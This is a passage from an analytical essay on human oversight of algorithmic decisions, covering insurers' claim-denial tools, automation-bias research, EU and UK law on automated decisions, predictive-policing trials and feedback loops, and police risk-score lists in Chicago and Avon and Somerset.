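The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation in which the subcommittee's majority staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The finding cannot show how much of the increase the tool caused, because UnitedHealth changed the contractor and the review process at the same time. Stricter physicians could have produced the same increase without any software.

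The latest filings concern whether members overpaid for their insurance. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that they did, because a policy that promises a clinician's decision is worth more than one that delivers an algorithm's. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth respond with a filed-rate defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The filed-rate doctrine limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, even members who never had a claim refused could recover money for the missing human judgement.

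### PxDx and the batch signature

Cigna's system, PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is much simpler. It compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's illness and picks out claims where the pair is not on Cigna's approved list. A company doctor then signs the refusals. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he could submit 50 refusals in ten seconds.

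Cigna replied that PxDx is a sorting tool and does not use artificial intelligence. It said that the system covers about 50 inexpensive tests and procedures, pays most claims automatically, and runs after the treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The timing is a real difference from nH Predict, because a patient who gets an unexpected bill for a blood test is better off than one who has to leave a nursing home before she can walk.

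But the reply does not address who decides. The doctors had the competence and the formal authority to decide, but if the reported figures are right, they had 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too little time to take in a medical record. Whoever drew up the list of acceptable codes made the decision. Using such a list may be a good way to handle claims for cheap tests, since a doctor who spent ten minutes on each of 300,000 claims would need 50,000 hours. An insurer that chooses this method should say that a rule refused the claim, and not present the doctor's signature as a medical review.

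The patients' allegations remain unproven. Hoff (2026) reports for the legal news service Law360 that on 30 October 2026 they asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members. The court could certify these members as a class without deciding whether Cigna did anything wrong, because certification depends on whether their claims are similar enough to try together.

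### What people do with a model's advice

A reviewer who has time and authority may still use them badly. Psychologists first studied automation bias in cockpits and control rooms. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when the other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

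Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify the same mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

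Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small, and because it used written cases, no patient could object to a wrong diagnosis.

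In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the conditions under which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. People who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong let more wrong suggestions through. Disagreeing meant only a little extra work for them, and a care coordinator who feared for her job would have a far stronger reason to agree.

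Advice can also change what people care about. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to decide whether to release defendants before trial or to grant government loans for home improvements. Some of them saw a risk score. The score improved their predictions, but it also made them give more weight to risk. As a result, they lent 8.3% less in the loan task, and the racial gap in detention widened by 1.9% in the bail task. A loan programme exists partly to help people who cannot borrow elsewhere, so an official who starts to think mainly about default neglects that purpose, even if her forecasts improve. The participants, however, were not officials and had no experience of either task.

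### When people override

The opposite failure is to reject good advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. Like the New York study, it dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override.

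The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking facts. Averaging the results of all the judges would have hidden this group and made a ban on overrides look justified. A lender that tracks each officer's overrides could let those who override well continue to do so. It would need many cases, though, because an officer who overrides the model 20 times a year could look skilled for several years through luck alone.

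### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise public algorithms and concludes from the research that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. They fail to notice a model's errors and often override it when it is right. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend a score on its merits can point to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that official instead of on those who bought the tool.

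Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned form of oversight works in practice. He wants the public to then be able to review the plan and reject it. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

The second step depends heavily on the first, which some evidence contradicts. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and other records to judge the score against.

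The design of the task also affects how readily people accept wrong suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, such as asking for their own answer first or making them wait. These reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants disliked the most effective versions, so staff who can choose their own software may avoid them. Warnings work less well when people can dismiss them quickly, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 before sending a mistaken order.

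These results show that human review can work, but Green's demand for evidence still applies. An insurer could collect that evidence easily. It could insert 100 files with deliberately wrong projections among the thousands that its physicians see, stop any resulting decision before it reached a patient, and count how many of the errors the physicians caught. The insurer could fairly claim that physicians decide if they caught 80, but not if they caught only five, however many physicians it employed.

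### The legal tests

American rules for health insurers mostly forbid leaving coverage decisions entirely to software. Under federal guidance from February 2024, an algorithm may help predict a patient's needs but cannot dictate coverage alone, and a California law in force since January 2025 bars decisions based solely on AI, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. An insurer could claim that a decision was not based "solely" on AI because a person signed it, unless somebody examines what that person did.

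Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, uses the same word. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In their 2018 guidelines, the European data protection authorities added that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover three of the five conditions and leave out time and penalties, though a reviewer with one second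 per file cannot consider all the data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court reasoned that, if this were accepted, neither company would be answerable under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the agency would say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

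Under the ruling, the score's effect matters more than the reviewer's powers. If a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case, the score remains within Article 22 even if a bank clerk has full authority to approve the loan. The Court did not say how strong the influence must be. Article 22 probably covers a lender that refuses 95% of applicants with a poor score, but it may not cover one that treats the score as one of ten factors. By the same reasoning, a projection like nH Predict's could itself count as a decision in Europe if reviewers nearly always followed it. The parties in the Minnesota case dispute whether reviewers did so with nH Predict.

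Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on this subject took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A parallel rule covers the police. The Act puts the substance of the European guidelines into statute, but it also relaxes the law. Firms may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances if they tell people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. British lenders therefore have less reason than before to present an automated decision as a human one. The strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health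 or ethnicity.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Developers of high-risk systems, which include those for assessing creditworthiness, for pricing life and health insurance and for several police uses, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties do not yet bind banks or insurers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, for these uses to 2 December 2027.

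Article 14 is the only one of these rules to mention automation bias by name. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias. The trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that this is a weak safeguard, because those doctors had learned about the limits of AI and still followed bad advice. An institution could meet the requirement by covering the bias briefly in a training course, but it would learn more about its overseers by planting some errors and checking who noticed them.

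## Crime forecasts for places and the data they generate

Police forces also use models to predict where crime will happen, so they can send patrols there. They can check these forecasts only against recorded crimes, which depend partly on where officers went. The best-known program was PredPol, an American product that its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021.

### A background rate and its aftershocks

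PredPol's designers borrowed their model from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglary follows a similar pattern, because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. The software divides a city into squares and estimates a crime rate for each. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the rate for square n at time t as

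λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the square, and μₙ is the square's background rate, which reflects the past year's records. The sum covers every earlier recorded crime in the square, and tᵢ is the time of the i-th crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω determines how fast the extra risk fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, with θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.1. Just after a burglary, the rate rises by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, to 0.03. A week later the extra risk has fallen to about 0.005, and after a month it has almost gone.

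Nobody can see which burglaries are aftershocks, so the software uses provisional values of μ, θ and ω to calculate the probability that each crime is one. In the example, a second burglary a week after the first has a probability of 0.005/0.025, or 20%. The software then uses these probabilities to improve the values, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

A simple hotspot map counts the crimes in each square over a fixed period. A seven-day map, for example, gives equal weight to every burglary in the past seven days and ignores older ones. PredPol gradually reduces the weight of each crime as it ages and adds the long-run crime rate. The version used in the trials took only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, with no information about residents.

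### The field trials

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately chose 20 squares per shift, each 150 metres across. A random draw decided whether officers received the software's map or the analyst's, and they did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions and dealt with burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

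The software was better than the analyst at predicting where these crimes would occur. In the Southwest division, the software's squares contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, each measured on days when officers did not receive that map. Randomly placed squares would have contained about 1%, and a seven-day hotspot map would have captured 2.9%.

Much of the software's advantage may have come from the background rate rather than the aftershocks. It chose 97% of the same squares the next day and 62% a month later, while the analyst, who followed recent crimes, kept only 3% after a month. A plain count of the past year's crimes would also have kept selecting the same places. The researchers compared the software with three-day and seven-day maps, so the trial does not show how much the more elaborate formula improves on a year-long count.

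The evidence that the forecasts reduced crime is weaker. Every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the software's squares was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%. The effect for the analyst's squares was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

The random draw determined which map officers used, but not how long they patrolled. On a day with many burglaries, officers spend more time answering calls and have less time for the squares, so crime would be higher when patrol time was lower even if the patrols prevented nothing. The difference between the two estimated effects is also well within the range of chance. Comparing the days directly avoids the problem of patrol time. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the software's map and 347 on the 62 days with the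 analyst's. These figures are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its board of advisors, which they disclosed in the paper.

Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own forecasting model, which used earlier property crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. For seven months in 2012, three districts sent officers on overtime to blocks the model picked out, while three similar districts sent theirs to ordinary hotspots. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood for the research institute RAND, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the forecasts.

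The evaluators offer three possible explanations for not detecting an effect. Six districts may have been too few. The police also failed to carry out the plan, since the monthly strategy meetings never took place and the hours of work fell by more than 60%. Finally, the forecasts may have added little to what officers could learn from a hotspot map. In two of the forecast districts, property crime did fall by 35% relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, when officers were working hardest. But those two districts had their own tactics and more supervision, so the forecasts may have contributed little to the drop.

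In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) studied what officers should do with a crime forecast. They used another program, HunchLab, and randomly divided 20 police districts into four equal groups. The first group carried on as usual without the software. In the second, officers were told at the start of their shift about the map squares where the software predicted crime. The third group also assigned a marked car to patrol only those squares, and the fourth did the same with an unmarked car. Each group did this for three months against property crime and three months against violent crime.

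Property crime in the predicted squares was 31% lower than expected when a marked car patrolled them, and none of the other arrangements produced a meaningful reduction. Even this result is uncertain, because there were so few crimes in such small areas. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, lists the fall as statistically significant but rates the experiment as a whole "No Effects". A follow-up paper, *Was the pope to blame?*, describes the experiment as one that "worked practically, but not statistically". In any case, the result doesn't show that the forecasts helped, since a marked car patrolling the squares on an ordinary hotspot map might have done just as well.

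### What counts as an accurate forecast

In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, an American news organisation, checked 23,631 predictions that Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to the police. This seems to contradict the Los Angeles trial, in which the software did about twice as well as an analyst.

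Most of the contradiction arises because the two analyses used different measures. The Markup measured precision, the share of predictions that came true, while Mohler and colleagues measured recall, the share of crimes that fell inside the predicted squares. In Southwest, 46 crimes occurred in 4,680 predicted squares (40 a day for 117 days), a precision of about 1%. Those squares were still nearly five times as likely to contain a crime as squares chosen at random. The Plainfield figure shows that an officer sent to a predicted square would almost never find the predicted crime, but on its own it does not show whether the software did better there than random selection.

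Patrols complicate both measures. If a burglar sees a police car and goes home, a correct forecast looks like a false alarm. In Southwest, the share of crimes in the software's squares was 3.9% on days when officers patrolled them, compared with 4.7% on days when they did not have the map. The researchers expected such a fall because patrols should prevent some crimes. But the difference is between 38 crimes and 46, which could easily be chance. Prevention probably doesn't explain the Plainfield result, because a police captain there told The Markup that the department had seldom, if ever, used the forecasts.

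If police send extra patrols to a square where crime was forecast and record none, they cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrols prevented the crime. A force can avoid this problem by withholding some forecasts at random and checking them against what happens without extra patrols. Patrols can also make a bad forecast look right, because officers in a predicted square may notice drug dealing that they would have missed elsewhere.

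### How patrols can mislead the next forecast

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this second error with a simple mathematical model. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district it represents. If he discovers a crime, he adds a ball of that district's colour. He adds no ball for the other district, even if crimes occurred there.

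Suppose two districts have equal crime rates, and a patrol in either discovers a crime 10% of the time. District A starts with 60 recorded crimes and District B with 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. If the force allocates patrols in proportion to these records, about 60 of the next 100 patrols go to A and find six crimes, and 40 go to B and find four. The totals are now 66 and 44, so A still has 60% of the records. The new data seem to confirm the old, and the force doesn't learn that the crime rates are equal.

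The split changes slightly at random in each round, with no tendency to return to equality. District A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on the starting counts. With 60 and 40 records, A will probably end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols. If each district starts with a single record, every possible long-run split is equally likely.

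If two districts have different crime rates, one eventually gets nearly all the patrols, even when the difference is small. The table gives average figures for a force that makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them between districts A and B according to the previous month's records. A patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Records from A | Records from B |
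|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 29.8 | 77.2 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9.2 | 99.9 |

In the second month, patrols match the true crime rates almost exactly. The force then overshoots because it counts B's higher crime rate again every month, on top of the extra patrols B has already received because of it. By month 25, B has about ten times as many patrols as A, although it has only 10% more crime.

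The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more between districts and when the force keeps its records for a shorter time. In the basic urn model, which keeps every record for ever, two districts that start with 50 records each would need about 150,000 more before B received two-thirds of the patrols. The mathematical result describes where the process ends, but a real city with a small difference in crime rates might never get near that point. In Los Angeles, PredPol used records from the past 365 days, a much longer period than the one in the table.

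Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data that go into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. With two districts, the force keeps each record of a discovered crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In month 25, it would keep about 9% of the 99.9 records from B and 91% of the 9.2 from A, leaving 9.2 and 8.4. Their ratio is 1.1, the same as the true ratio of the crime rates. The force could also keep all the records and divide each district's count by its number of patrols, which wastes less information.

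The correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at discovering crime in both districts. If officers search more people in B, they will find more drugs there per patrol, and the corrected data will still overstate crime in B. The correction also requires a record of where officers go, which many crime databases lack. Mohler and colleagues suggest that future models should take patrol times and locations into account.

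### Why victims' reports behave differently

Most burglaries enter police records because a victim calls, and a victim in district A can call even if every patrol is in district B. Ensign and colleagues therefore added reported crimes to their urn model and found that these reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it.

The effect can be large. Take the same crime rates, 10% and 11%, give reported and discovered crimes equal weight, and let y be B's share of patrols. District B adds 0.11 to the records through reports and 0.11y through patrols. District A adds 0.10 through reports and 0.10(1 − y) through patrols. The split stops changing when B's share of the new records equals its share of patrols:

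y = 0.11(1 + y) / (0.31 + 0.01y)

The solution is y ≈ 0.536, so B gets 53.6% of the patrols, compared with its 52.4% share of crime. Without reports, B would eventually get all the patrols. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences such as drug possession, which usually have no victim to report them, and much less dangerous for the burglaries and car thefts in the Los Angeles trial.

This calculation assumes that victims report the same share of crimes everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that drops this assumption. The models used only victims' reports and predicted too few hotspots in districts where people seldom reported crimes. This kind of error does not necessarily grow over time. If two districts each have 100 burglaries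 and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the first will get twice as many patrols every year, and that ratio will stay the same unless the patrols change how often people report. Under-reporting also does a different kind of harm from over-policing, because it leaves victims in the second district with less protection.

### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The most influential warning about PredPol came from a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They ran its published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and used health surveys to estimate where people actually used drugs. When they added the crimes that patrols would discover to the data, the forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use and sent officers back to the same places. According to Semsar and colleagues, those places were mainly minority and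 low-income neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac concluded that predictive policing "is predicting future policing, not future crime", a remark quoted by the American Mathematical Society.

Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data to compare the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. The estimated rates of drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of the police to the first area, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. In 300 simulated years, the split produced by PredPol's own algorithm fluctuated widely, but with the correction it varied around the right value.

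Both simulations used drug crime, where the loop should be strongest, and neither involved real patrols. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined arrests by real patrols during the Los Angeles trial. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers had the software's map and days when they had the analyst's. Officers made more arrests in the squares the software marked, but no more relative to the amount of crime there.

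This is good evidence that switching from the analyst to the software did not make arrests more racially unequal during those months. The arrests could still have been unfair, since the analyst's map could have had the same bias as the software's. The maps alternated from day to day and drew on the same records, so a feedback loop that developed over several years would not have shown up in the comparison.

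The Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues compares forecasts with hotspot maps over a longer period. It begins with the city's crime records and assigns officers to neighbourhoods for 300 days from January 2019. One officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, two have a 75% chance and three have 87.5%. The researchers tested PredPol and two kinds of hotspot map, one based on a month of records and one on a year or more. They ran eight scenarios 20 times each. The scenarios differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether victims' reports entered the data.

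Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of police in five scenarios, and in police relative to crime in six. But police became more unequally distributed between individual neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the map with a longer history. PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, although the racial gap in police shares usually grew faster under the one-month map. By the last day, the map with the longer history was the most accurate in six scenarios.

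The direction of the bias depended on the data. When PredPol used only data on aggravated assaults, its forecasts increasingly directed police to Black neighbourhoods, but with data on all types of crime, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. A police force therefore cannot assume that its forecasts will burden the same groups as those in Oakland.

The simulation has important limits, because it assumes that the police database lists every crime, that every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate and that patrols never deter anyone. Deterrence could weaken the loop, because if patrols prevented burglaries, victims would report fewer and the next forecast would send fewer officers. PredPol's faster trend suggests that it would eventually have become less fair than the hotspot maps, but this is uncertain because the trends changed direction when the pattern of crime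 in the city changed. Even so, the comparison weakens the case for a common remedy, replacing forecasting software with a hotspot map, because the city would still send officers to places with many recorded crimes and the loop could continue.

### Place forecasts in 2026

Some early users have given up these forecasts. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing its budget, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing two months later. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, a larger police-technology company, took over some of its engineers and patents. SoundThinking, then called ShotSpotter, had already bought the forecasting product HunchLab in 2018.

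Interest in mapping crime hotspots continues in Britain, but it is hard to find out which forces use software for it and how. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that police forces, which are not required to use the government's register of algorithmic tools, had published only two entries in it by 2025. The researchers brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to assess possible uses of AI. All three groups that rated hotspot mapping judged it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Every group that considered risk scores for individuals rejected them.

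Jorgensen and colleagues doubt that software can usefully predict crime in very small areas from hour to hour, because so few crimes occur in each. They see more promise in identifying places where violence persists, by combining police records with data from hospitals and ambulances. This would also weaken the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime, since an ambulance crew records a stabbing whether or not the police were patrolling the street.

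## Risk scores for individuals and the grounds for suspicion

Some police forces score individuals as well as mapping crime hotspots. A score can lead an officer to visit someone because of what other people with a similar record have done. Long before police had the software, philosophers of law were arguing about whether this can be justified.

### The gatecrasher case

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen posed the problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organiser issued no tickets, so nobody can prove that he paid, and no witness saw who climbed the fence. If the organiser sues a spectator chosen at random, the probability that this man did not pay is 50.1%. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false, so the organiser should win. Yet few people would hold the man liable.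 The organiser could sue all thousand spectators on the same evidence, and if he won every case, 499 people would pay twice.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a person needs a causal link to what he did. A witness who truthfully reports seeing the man on the fence does so because he climbed it. The organiser's figures have no such link to this man.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) focused on whether the evidence is sensitive to the truth. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the case based on the figures would be just as strong. They also pointed out that a spectator who expects courts to rely on such figures has no reason to pay, because paying will not reduce his chance of losing the case.

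Others object that the verdict is unfair. David Wasserman (1991) argued that it treats the man as if he were bound to behave like the majority, when he could decide for himself whether to pay.

The main reply, which Frederick Schauer defended in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that all evidence is probabilistic. A court that believes an eyewitness also relies on a generalisation, that people who see things from nearby in good light are usually right. If 950 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid, a court that rejected the 95% figure but trusted a witness who is right 70% of the time would prefer the weaker evidence.

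Schauer is right that all evidence relies on generalisation. But the witness would accuse about 70% of the people who climbed the fence and 30% of those who paid, whereas the organiser's figures apply equally to both groups. A risk score falls in between. The tool in the earlier example flagged 80% of future offenders and 5% of everyone else, so it distinguishes them to some extent. However, it relies on facts such as age and past arrests, which do not change when a person decides not to offend.

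### Suspicion and proof

Police can act on much less than proof of guilt. In the United States an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which under the Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) must rest on specific facts that the officer can state. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the code that governs stop and search in England and Wales, a known previous conviction cannot by itself support reasonable suspicion.

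The lower standard weakens the gatecrasher objection. A steward may reasonably question everyone standing beside a broken fence, even if most of them paid, because an innocent spectator loses only a minute. A search or an arrest harms him more, so it needs better grounds.

A high risk score may not provide grounds for suspicion, because it often concerns a different question. Suppose a man really has a 75% chance of committing one offence in the next year. If the police stop him on a random day, the chance that the offence falls on that day is 0.75/365, or about 0.2%. The score may be a good reason to offer him a place on a training course, but an officer who wants to search him needs a reason to think he is carrying something now.

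### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology had built the underlying model to predict who would be killed. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation for RAND, describes the model's two inputs. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of such victims one step further away, among people arrested with the subject's co-arrestees. Police headquarters then adjusted the list using its own intelligence.

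A person could therefore get a high score because of what happened to someone else. The score was only weakly linked to the person's own conduct, although it was associated with violence. In the following year, 0.7% of the people on the list died by homicide, about 233 times the rate among residents without a criminal record. Still, more than 99% of the people on the list were not killed, and the list included only three of the city's 405 homicide victims.

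Saunders and colleagues tested the list's effect by comparing its members with people who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories but were not on it. Being on the list did not make people less likely to be shot or killed, but listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the matched group, and given its standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7 times. Arrest for a shooting was the only one of the five outcomes tested that differed clearly between the groups.

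People on the list may have committed more shootings, or detectives may have looked for suspects on the list. The department told the researchers that officers consulted the list after shootings. The dates of the shootings might have shown which explanation was right, but they were missing for four of the nine arrests. If the department's account is correct, officers used a model of who might be killed to decide whom to suspect of shooting somebody else.

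The study is a weak test of what a good prevention programme could do. Commanders received almost no guidance, and the list never came up in two-thirds of the management presentations that the researchers observed. Officers mostly just contacted the people on it more often. Hollywood, quoting a reviewer, told ABC7 Chicago that nobody should be surprised that handing out a list achieved little.

Robert McDaniel was on the first list. A police commander visited his home in 2013 and warned him not to commit more crimes. He had several arrests for minor offences and one misdemeanour conviction. According to Matt Stroud's investigation for The Verge, summarised in Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, neighbours who noticed the police attention took McDaniel for an informer, and gunmen later shot him twice. If the visits led to the shootings, the prediction helped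 cause what it predicted. His case cannot show that this happened to others, and the RAND study found no general increase in shootings of listed people.

Later versions used more personal information, including a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence and weapons, and the number of times they had been shot. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, or 399,412 people by July 2018. This included people arrested for minor traffic offences but not gunshot victims with no arrests.

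The police claimed that the list included about 78% of homicide victims (Miller, 2016, *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"*). That figure would be unimpressive if it counted everyone with a score, since 79% of the homicide victims in the RAND study had a criminal history. The developers said that 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This would be much better than the first list, but the inspector general found that neither the police department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

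Police also used the scores for purposes well beyond prevention. From March 2015 officers mentioned them in arrest reports, and commanders could use them to select people for tougher prosecution. The model counted arrests that had not led to a conviction, so a man acquitted in court could later face harsher charges partly because of the original arrest. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person could stay out of trouble for that whole period and keep the same score, which is an example of the gatecrasher problem. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data confirmed only 16.3% as members.

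The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019. Its federal grant had run out, and it had never obtained the model from the university that built it.

### Avon and Somerset's models

Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, built at least 23 predictive models, Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a 2026 investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED. They covered burglary, missed court dates, disappearances and domestic abuse, among other things. The journalists obtained performance data for 13 of the models and gave it to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems.

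Eticas found that a model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have gone on to commit a burglary. The force says it never deployed the model and that an automatic process kept producing audit results from an old file. This may well be true, and if so, the low precision harmed nobody.

The Offender Management App was in use, and the force designed it to hold data on around 300,000 people. Wilding and Burgess link it to the model that Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) lists as "Offender", with a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 33.9%. For every 1,000 people who reoffend, such a model flags 339, misses 661 and wrongly flags about 110 others. Together with the stated accuracy of 99.2%, these figures imply that only about 1% of the people in the test reoffended.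 A flagged person would then be more than 70 times as likely to reoffend as the average person in the test, a much better result than the burglary model's.

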